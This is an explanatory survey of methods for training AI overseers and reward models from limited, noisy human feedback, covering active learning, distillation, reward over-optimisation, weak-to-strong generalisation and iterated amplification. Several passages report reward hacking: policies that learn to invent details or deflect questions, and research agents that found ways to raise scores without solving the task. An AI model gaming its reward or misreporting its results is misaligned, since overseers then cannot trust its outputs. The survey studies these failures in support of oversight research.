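One way to use scarce human feedback is to ask people about the cases where their answers would be most useful for training. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the human comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called disagreement a crude measure and suggested estimating how useful each answer would be instead.

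Later papers differ on which pairs to choose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, where the reward model gives each output about a 50% chance of winning. The answer to such a pair carries about one bit of information, compared with 0.29 bits on average when the model gives one output a 95% chance. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) proposed two methods that instead favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Their system achieved similar or better results with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

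A clear contrast between good and bad outputs is useful for training a policy, even if it's easy to predict which one people will prefer. An overseer needs to be accurate near the boundary between good and bad, so near-ties are more useful for training it. But if two outputs are equally good, people's answers are close to random, and collecting more of them won't help.

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. The algorithm chose questions using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. It also updated both the reward model and the policy as answers arrived, so the choice of questions may explain only part of the gain. The paper predicts a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this is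 an extrapolation.

All these methods depend on the reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong about some kind of output, the methods will not prioritize those outputs for human feedback.

### Learning from unlabelled episodes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, posed a related problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The policy sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete runs of a task), but its performance on all of them counts. In some versions the policy can choose which episodes to have scored, and in others the choice is random. The simplest approach they describe has four steps:

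1. The policy completes many episodes, and the overseer scores a few.
2. A reward model trains on the scored episodes.
3. The reward model estimates the rewards for the rest, and the training program gives less weight to uncertain estimates.
4. The policy trains on both kinds of episode, and the cycle repeats.

Using the unlabelled episodes is worthwhile only if it works better than discarding them. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) found in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* that unlabelled data isn't guaranteed to reduce the number of labels needed without further assumptions. Here the assumption is that something visible in every episode correlates with the overseer's score.

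Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose true reward comes from a detailed human inspection. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result well, and later that checking for visible dirt is a quicker substitute. It also has to learn when these substitutes fail. If it sweeps the mess under a rug, the user will look happy but the inspection will go badly. The robot can learn this from a few real inspections, provided some of them cover rooms where it has hidden the mess.

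*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested a first test in a simple control task, which was to give the reward on a random 10% of episodes and check whether learning was nearly as fast. *TraPO* (2025) trained a language model on reasoning problems with 10% of them labelled, and reports results close to full supervision. For an unlabelled problem, the reward can be agreement with the answer the model gives most often. This reward can reinforce the model's mistakes if used alone, but the labelled problems counteract this by rewarding correct answers. However, these problems have definite right answers, which the cases an overseer must judge often lack.

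Reward models can also learn from unlabelled comparisons. *PerSPL* (2026) trains a reward model on human-labelled comparisons, then uses the model's confident predictions on unlabelled ones as new labels. It trains a fresh reward model on both sets of labels and repeats the process. It calibrates the reward model's confidence using only the human labels, but a confident mistake can still become a training label for the next round.

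### Letting a large model label for a small one

Labels also go further if a large model learns from them first. Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time*, analysed a method with two steps:

1. Train a large, possibly slow model on the human labels.
2. Have it label a big collection of fresh inputs, and train the small model on those.

Boix-Adserà describes this as learning followed by distilling. It saves labels because a model that can fit the task perfectly needs fewer of them. If some model in the large class makes almost no errors, one counterexample can rule out a bad candidate, and the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. If every small model makes mistakes, training has to find the one that makes the fewest, and the number grows as 1/ε² because it takes many examples to tell an error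 rate of 10% from one of 11%. With ε at 1%, these terms are 100 and 10,000, before multiplying by constants.

The proof uses a simple case in which three kinds of request lie along a line, and the right verdicts are, in order, "allow", "block" and "allow". A small model that can split the line at only one point has to get one kind wrong. If the middle kind is common, the model does best by getting the rarer end wrong. Finding out which end is rarer may take thousands of requests, but these don't need labels, so three labels, one for each kind, are enough.

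The method also limits how much the large model's mistakes can hurt. If it is wrong on a fraction ε₀ of inputs, then with enough fresh inputs the small model's error is, with high probability, at most

best possible error for a small model + 2ε₀ + ε

Urner and colleagues tested the method on separating images of the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The small model was a linear classifier, and the large one was far too slow for practical use. With 3,500 labels and about 55,000 unlabelled images, the small model performed as well as it did with 20,000 labels alone. At $10 a label, the labels would cost $35,000 instead of $200,000.

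The saving depends on finding a large model that learns the task almost perfectly from few labels. A pretrained language model might come close on routine judgements, but it may not on an overseer's hardest cases.

A developer can also choose which new inputs to label. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used a small reward model, which checks each step of a mathematical solution, to select the examples it was least certain about from a pool of more than a million. A strong reasoning model then labelled them. The resulting reward model scored 75.0%, then a record, on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in worked solutions. The paper estimates that annotation cost 6% as much as in earlier work.

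### Over-optimisation

A reward model that predicts human choices well can still be a bad target for training. The policy changes to get higher scores, so it moves towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. This is called over-optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the policy produces it | True acceptability | Reward model's score |
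|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks A above B, and those two make up 98% of outputs, so it looks reliable on ordinary samples. The developer could then draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n). With one draw, the average acceptability is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84 because the kept output is more often A. With a hundred, it drops to 0.47 because C turns up at least once 87% of the time and always gets the highest score when it does.

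Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the person. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller "proxy" reward models trained on 90,000 of them. Gao and colleagues then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two, and found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

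best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). For illustration, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. Choosing the best of 22,000 would give a gain of only 0.75, even though the proxy's score would be higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

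Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell off more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. A KL penalty, a common safeguard, lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

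For the true quality to fall, the errors in the scores have to favour particular outputs. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error doesn't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores still raises the true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise argues that an imperfect reward model doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. One that scored every output too high by the same amount would do no harm.

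In recent experiments, the gold score has either fallen or levelled off as the proxy score rose. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from marking answers against written criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the gold score levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. One proxy gave higher scores to answers with confident, specific claims, and another to answers that appeared diligent. The policies learned to make up details about things that don't exist or to deflect factual questions.

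### How far the labels can stretch

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons cover at most 2M different outputs, and nobody has information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those outputs, and the expected maximum of m random draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(log m). The formula also implies that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow as log M, since a smaller K wastes some of the labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

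They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the peak gold scores closely, and much better than growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. They used best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy or use human labels.

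In the idealised formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only 40%. By the same formula, a method that does 10% better with 200,000 labels achieves a gain that would otherwise take 13 times as many. A tenfold saving in labels may therefore mean only a modest improvement in the policy.

Collecting labels on the policy's current behaviour may help more. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, one policy playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey,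 also reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

Another option is to train the overseer on written feedback as well as scores. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared two proxies for an expert model. One learned only the expert's scores, and policies over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round. The other also learned the expert's written feedback and was harder to over-optimise. If the same holds for human reviewers, it strengthens the case for recording their reasons along with their verdicts.

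### Rare, serious failures

Rare failures are the hardest to learn because random sampling seldom finds any. If one output in 10,000 contains a serious hidden flaw, a set of 700 comparisons (1,400 outputs) has an 87% chance of including no flawed outputs.

The methods for making a few labels go further don't solve this. Three reward models trained without examples of disguised backdoors may all give the code high scores, and without disagreement between them, no question would go to a human. A reward model that labels its own training data would label the backdoor as good with high confidence. The guarantee for the two-step method covers only average error, so the large model could still miss every one of these flaws.

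Optimisation can then make the rare failure common, as it did with output C. If people are still labelling the policy's current outputs, they will have plenty of examples to learn from. These examples help only if people can recognise the flaw and the failure does no lasting damage during training.

Amodei and colleagues discuss several precautions for rare catastrophes. Fixed rules work when there are only a few dangers and the designers know them all. The policy can also do more of its learning in simulation, or train on an objective that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In the code-review example, the company could plant flaws in harmless code changes and add the altered changes to the training comparisons. This would give it as many reliably labeled examples as it wanted, but only of flaws that someone had thought to plant.

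## Training an overseer from inconsistent feedback

The right answer is known for a planted flaw, but most of an overseer's training labels are people's opinions, and people disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the people who labelled the model's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between two replies.

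How often annotators agree depends heavily on the question. In *RMB* (2024), a set of tests for reward models, annotators agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% of the time on harmlessness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

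### Why labels conflict

Suppose two reviewers in the code-review example give opposite verdicts on the same change. One of them may have misread a line or clicked the wrong button. If such mistakes are independent and less common than correct verdicts, the majority of a large enough group will be right.

A reviewer's standards can also change. In March, a reviewer might approve any code change that passes its tests, but by June, after a break-in, insist on a security check as well. Averaging the March and June verdicts gives a standard the reviewer never held. The company would do better to date each verdict and ask the reviewer to judge some of the old changes again.

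Sometimes reviewers disagree even when they understand a change equally well. They may differ, for example, over whether fixing a bug today is worth a small risk of an outage. More verdicts give a more precise estimate of the share of reviewers who would approve the change, but that share depends on how the reviewers were chosen.

The reviewers may also all make the same mistake, such as trusting code because it is tidy and well commented. They then agree, and every extra verdict makes the student more confident in the wrong answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against testing a model with the same group of labellers who trained it. A good result shows that the model fits their judgements, but not that those judgements reflect what the developer cares about.

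Averaging reviewers' verdicts moves the result towards a correct answer only when they differ because of slips, and agreement rates can't distinguish slips from real disagreement. If 16% of the verdicts on a change are "block", each reviewer may have a 16% chance of blocking it by mistake, or 16% of reviewers may object to it. Asking the same reviewers again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two, because objections should recur and most slips should not.

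Carelessness probably explains only part of the disagreement between annotators. To qualify as annotators for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, people had to judge at least 9 of 10 easy comparisons correctly. On the real comparisons, their average agreement was still only 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* likewise describes significant disagreement among labellers who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent. Many of its comparisons, especially those between similar outputs, had no clear right answer.

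### What random errors cost

The cost of slips is easy to estimate if every question has a right answer and each label is wrong with the same probability η. Count "approve" as +1 and "block" as −1. When the right verdict is "approve", the average label is

(1 − η)(+1) + η(−1) = 1 − 2η

Errors therefore shrink the signal from 1 to 1 − 2η. The random variation in an average of n labels shrinks as 1/√n, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect. In general, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about

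1 / (1 − 2η)²

This is 4 when η is 0.25 and 25 when η is 0.4. When η is 0.5, the labels carry no information.

The rate at which two labellers agree gives an estimate of η if their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so this rate is a = (1 − η)² + η². Rearranging gives (1 − 2η)² = 2a − 1, so the factor is 1/(2a − 1).

| Comparisons | Agreement | Implied error rate η | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
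|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, hardest cases | 65% | 0.23 | 3.3 times |
| Helpfulness in *RMB* | 70% | 0.18 | 2.5 times |
| InstructGPT's training data | 72.6% | 0.16 | 2.2 times |
| Harmlessness in *RMB* | 86% | 0.08 | 1.4 times |

If 10,000 perfect judgements would train an overseer for $100,000, using judgements as noisy as InstructGPT's would raise the cost to about $220,000. That is affordable, but the estimate assumes that labellers disagree only by mistake and that they make their mistakes independently, and both assumptions are doubtful. If some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, buying more labels won't remove it. If labellers share mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Two reviewers who always made the same mistakes would never disagree, so their estimated error rate would be zero.

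Errors also cluster on close comparisons. The error rate η may be close to 0.5 when two outputs are nearly equal and close to zero when one is obviously better. An overseer's labels are therefore least reliable near the boundary between good and bad, where it most needs to be accurate.

### Repeated labels and corrected losses

The simplest remedy for slips is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, individual labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers slip independently and equally often, 72% agreement implies that each is wrong about 17% of the time. A majority of three labellers would then be wrong only when at least two of them slip, which happens about 8% of the time, and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close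 to the observed 77%. But the prediction would be the same if nobody slipped and 83% of people sincerely preferred one summary while 17% preferred the other. Voting finds the popular answer either way, but that answer is the right one only if the disagreement comes from slips.

Labeling the same comparison more than once is a poor use of money for training when new outputs are easy to get. Suppose the company can afford 3,000 labels with an error rate of 0.16. By the formula above, 3,000 comparisons with one label each are worth about 1,390 perfect labels, while 1,000 comparisons with three labels each are worth about 740. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where a wrong label can cause a student's correct answer to be scored as an error, and for rare failures, where the company has few examples to label.

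Another remedy is to build the errors into the loss. If the student gives the correct verdict a probability q, the chance that a fallible reviewer records that verdict is

(1 − η)q + η(1 − q)

and training applies cross-entropy to this number, which limits the damage from any one slip. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time is the same correction with η at 0.05.

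The correction assumes that the developer knows the error rate η and that it is the same for every input. The second assumption would fail if reviewers missed 5% of ordinary flaws but 60% of disguised backdoors. Most of the labels on backdoors would then be wrong, and the corrected loss would treat the correct ones as errors.

### Predicting a spread of opinion

When reviewers sincerely disagree, taking the majority vote throws away information that an operator could use. The developer can instead use the share of votes for each label as the training target. If six out of ten reviewers would block a change, its soft target is 60% "block".

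The output of a student trained this way is still ambiguous. A 60% output might mean that reviewers are likely to split six to four, or that they are likely to be unanimous but the student can't predict which verdict they will give. Someone with authority may need to settle a split, while uncertainty calls for a closer look at the code or more training data. To distinguish the two cases, the student has to predict the whole spread of verdicts, for example by predicting a separate one for each reviewer or group of reviewers. The developer must then record who gave each label and collect several labels on at least some of the changes.

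This approach assumes that the reviewers are the right people to ask. The company must also choose how many objections are enough to block a change. For a change to password storage, objections from three in ten reviewers might be enough.

### Distilling from several reward models

Conflicting labels can support several different reward models, and a developer may not know which to believe. One option is to train several and use all of them as teachers. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues did this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), with a language model that writes replies as the student.

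Fisch and colleagues began with a weakness in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Most pairs of replies have only one label, so the preferred reply wins 100% of the time in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in scores, so DPO can drive the probability of the losing reply towards zero, even if the label was a mistake. They also proved, for a simplified case, that some solutions with the lowest possible loss give almost no probability to the winning replies either, and put nearly all of it on replies that nobody compared.

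Distilling from a reward model avoids infinite scores. If π is the student's probability for a reply and π₀ is the probability before this training, the student has an implied score for each reply, s = β log(π/π₀), where β is a constant. Training matches differences in this implied score to differences in the reward model's score r:

loss = [(r_A − r_B) − (s_A − s_B)]²

When there are several reward models, each training batch uses the one whose scores are closest to the student's current scores, and the loss includes a KL penalty. In theory, the ideal version of this method maximizes improvement as measured by the reward model in the family that is least favourable to the student.

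Fisch and colleagues tested reward model distillation on written summaries. A separate reward model stood in for the true preferences, and it scored the longer summary higher in 61% of the pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying how often the longer summary was labeled better from 20% to 80%. The teachers were five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary was labeled better half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO, and the five-teacher version was generally the best. When it was labeled better more than 60% of the time, a single teacher worked best. The gain was small on another dataset without an artificial bias, where a judge model rated the five-teacher student's replies above DPO's in 49.7% of cases and below them in 46.9%.

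The method needs at least one teacher in the family that is roughly right. In this experiment, the researchers knew that length was the problem and designed the family around it. When they used snapshots from a single reward model's training run as the family, they saw no benefit. Including every possible reward model wouldn't work either, because any change would lower some teacher's score and the student would stay where it started.

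If the company suspects that its reviewers trust tidy code too much, it could train reward models for the code-review overseer on subsets of the feedback that differ in how often reviewers preferred the tidier code. If it doesn't suspect this, all of its reward models will probably overrate tidy code too.

### When the student knows more than its teacher

Shared mistakes are most likely when the work is too difficult for any of the reviewers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation by putting a small language model in the place of the human. The procedure has three parts:

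1. A weak model trains on correct answers, then labels new examples, making many mistakes.
2. A stronger model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. A copy of the stronger model trains on correct answers, which gives a ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0, so high fidelity is a failure here, although it is the aim when the teacher is a trusted judge.

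The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, though by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student |
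| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when the models were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling for the next |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT replies | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Further training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, which added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

The last task, reward modelling, is the closest of the three to training an overseer, and it had the weakest results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models that surpass people. They did not train a policy against any of these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the gains would remain under over-optimisation.

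A student can beat its teacher likely because it already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the labels only indicate which question to answer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the same explanation, based on a mathematical study of small networks learning a reward. In the language experiments, the student may have seen similar questions and answers during its original training. Burns and colleagues addressed this concern with an image model that had never trained on category labels. Its teacher, an old classifier named AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of images. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42.

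The confidence method adds a term to the loss that reinforces the student's own prediction, even where that prediction contradicts the teacher's label. It works if the student's predictions are usually better than the teacher's labels. With small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Copying the teacher's errors

A student trained to predict a weak teacher's labels may learn to predict the teacher's mistakes too. With unlimited data and a capable enough student, ordinary training should make the student imitate the teacher exactly, giving a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this imitation. In many cases, their students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. In the reward-modelling task, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass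 through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 0.05 to the PGR, but finding that point requires correct answers.

How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes depends on what kind of mistakes they are. In one test, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. When the errors were random, the student learned to ignore them and often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, the student quickly learned to copy them. In a more extreme test, they added the teacher's label to the text of each question, so the student only had to repeat it. Compared with the original tasks, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method.

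Remedies designed for random errors did little against a weak model's errors. A loss function meant to resist noisy labels gave no improvement. Training only on the labels the weak model was most confident in helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

However, larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But the teacher was a small language model, and the students had no practice in predicting its mistakes. Human mistakes may be much easier for language models to imitate, because they train on an enormous amount of human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic.

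Testing is also harder. If an overseer that may know more than its reviewers disagrees with them, it could be making an error or improving on their judgment. To tell which, the company in the code-review example would need code changes whose flaws emerged later, in use, so that it could score both the reviewers and the overseer against the same known outcomes.

### Better teachers and better labels

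One way to reduce imitation of a weak teacher's errors is to combine several teachers that make different errors. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapted AdaBoost, a classic method, to language models. A small model trains on easy questions, and the tokens it gets wrong receive more weight when the next small model trains. The small models then jointly answer harder questions, with the more accurate models counting for more, and a larger student trains on those answers. This improved the students by up to 3.2% on familiar kinds of questions and up to 2.4% on harder ones. All the teachers learned from the same easy questions, so they may have shared many weaknesses on the hard ones.

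The largest reported gain comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (covered in the newsletter Import AI, April 2026). The task was to predict people's preferences between chat replies, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

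One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, is a more flexible version of the corrected loss, in which the error rate varies from one input to another. It has four steps:

1. The student, before any training on the task, states which reply it prefers under several wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders.
2. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on inputs of each kind, using signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees.
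3. Bayes' rule combines the two opinions into a corrected label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method re-estimates the teacher's error rates and repeats the process.

Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better and the teacher picks B. If the teacher errs 30% of the time on such inputs, the weight for A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the corrected label is 63% for A. If the teacher errs only 10% of the time, the corrected label is 31% for A.

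The figure of 0.97 needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set also guided their choice of method. They also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The best method did transfer to checking mathematics and code, which the agents had not used in developing it. A second method transferred to mathematics but failed on code, where the student's untrained judgement was much weaker. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-rate method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the margin of error. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers had tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

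A student can also beat its teacher on the dataset it trained on but lose that advantage on others. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on other datasets for the same broad quality (helpfulness or harmlessness). One student had a PGR of 15.4 on the dataset it trained on, yet did worse than its teacher on another, after allowing for any loss on the original data. A PGR that high means the ceiling was barely above the teacher, so dividing by the gap inflated a small gain. With a teacher at 80%, a ceiling at 80.1% and a student at 81.5%, the PGR would be 15. Accuracy in percentage points is easier to interpret in such cases.

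Le and colleagues also tested SEAM, a 2025 method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose a label. In one setting, the student scored 9.95 and 6.25 points higher than its teacher on two unfamiliar datasets but 15.67 points lower on the dataset used for training.

Their own method adds a penalty when the student's internal activations move away from those of an untouched copy of the same model. The penalty is meant to keep training on one dataset from overwriting general knowledge about what makes a reply good. With it, one student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset grew from 0.60 to 4.41 points, and the method came first or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with earlier ones. However, one student trained this way scored 2.61 points below its teacher on new data, despite having beaten the teacher on its training data. A company that trains an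 overseer on one team's code reviews should therefore compare it with the reviewers on another team's code before using it there.

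## Repeated amplification and distillation

Weak-to-strong training uses people's unaided judgements and relies on the student model to improve on them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed improving people's judgements before training a model on them. In his scheme, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current model, and a new model learns to give that answer directly. Copies of the new model then help the person with harder questions, and the process repeats. Many writers call it IDA, short for iterated distillation and amplification.

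### How the loop works

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of securing a large computer network, which is too complex for one person to judge. A person can still split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might combine. Splitting these further produces questions that a person can answer alone, such as whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

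For the company that reviews code changes, the loop could work like this:

1. Reviewers answer very small questions on their own, such as whether one function checks its input, and a model trains on their answers.
2. A reviewer takes a larger question, such as whether a whole file handles passwords safely. The reviewer splits it into small questions, gives each one to a copy of the model, and combines the replies.
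3. The model trains to answer the larger question directly from the file, without the small questions.
4. Reviewers use copies of the improved model for still larger questions, until they reach "does this code change contain a hidden flaw?"

In each round the model has to learn to do only a little more than it already could, which should be easier than learning to reproduce an hour of assisted review all at once.

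A comment on Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of the scheme, shows how quickly the imitated team grows. If the initial model is useless and the person consults two copies of the current model in every round, the model from round one imitates one person. The model from round two imitates a team of three, a person with two such helpers, and the model from round n imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds the team has 1,023 people, although the model needs no more computation per answer than it did at the start. A model of fixed size couldn't reproduce ever larger teams exactly, so the real gains would be smaller.

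### What each step must preserve

Cotra writes each round as

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

where H is the human and A is the current model. She lists three conditions that seem necessary, though perhaps not sufficient:

- Distillation preserves alignment. If the teacher acts as its user wants, the faster student does too, without picking up new aims or losing anything the user cares about.
- Amplification preserves alignment. If each copy behaves well alone, the copies also behave well as a team.
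- At least some people can keep improving their answers by delegating, however hard the question is.

"Alignment" here has the narrow meaning of trying to do what the user wants, as Nguyen (2020) explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. An aligned model could still paint a wall the wrong shade of blue because it misjudged the user's taste. Christiano, who commented on part of the text, adds that iterated amplification is meant to prevent intentional catastrophes, not catastrophic mistakes.

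The loop also has to make progress, which requires the ability gained in amplification (Nguyen calls this *a*) to be greater than the ability lost in distillation (*d*). If a team scores 10 points higher than one copy and the student loses 4 of them, each round gains 6. If the team's advantage shrinks to 4 points and the student still loses 4, progress stops, even though the team is still better than its members.

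Cotra recommends cautious training methods for the distillation step, such as imitation. Christiano told Nguyen that he would rather train the model to maximise the approval of its overseer, the amplified team. This risks over-optimisation, because the model could learn to produce answers that the team rates too highly. The commenter who worked out the size of the team thought that the imitation version was safe but the reward version was not.

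### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five tasks with known answers. Their program ran four processes in parallel, with X as the model in training:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X. The program records each subquestion, each reply from X, and H's final answer.
2. A second model, the human predictor H′, trains on these records to make the same choices as H.
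3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X trains to give those answers directly.

The human predictor, H′, saves labour because H only has to supply enough examples to train it. H′ has less to learn than X, since it only chooses subquestions and combines the replies. But the replies change as X improves, so H has to keep supplying new examples throughout training. On-policy training likewise collects new attempts as the model changes.

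The table gives the five tasks and the number of times each one called on H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Ask about half the repeats, then start from there and ask again | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one of 64 variables, many of them defined from earlier ones? | Ask for the two values it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
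| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y along one-way links? | Ask for the best first step, then the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first asterisk with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

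Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 12 shuffles. H asks X where it is after 6, and X replies "position 40". H then asks where an item at position 40 is after another 6, X replies "position 17", and H answers 17. X trains on the original question and the answer 17, but not on the steps between them, so it may learn a quite different way to solve the problem.

X starts out answering at random, so at first H can answer only the questions that need no help from X. X learns those answers and can then help H with slightly harder questions. H gets correct replies to the most basic factual questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, but nobody gives X the correct answers to the full questions.

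H can improve on X's suggestions without knowing the right answer. In the shortest-path task, H gets two candidates for the first step and rejects any not directly linked from the start. If both remain, H asks X for their distances and picks the closer one. As long as X's distance estimates are better than chance, H's choice tends to be better than a single suggestion, and X learns from that choice.

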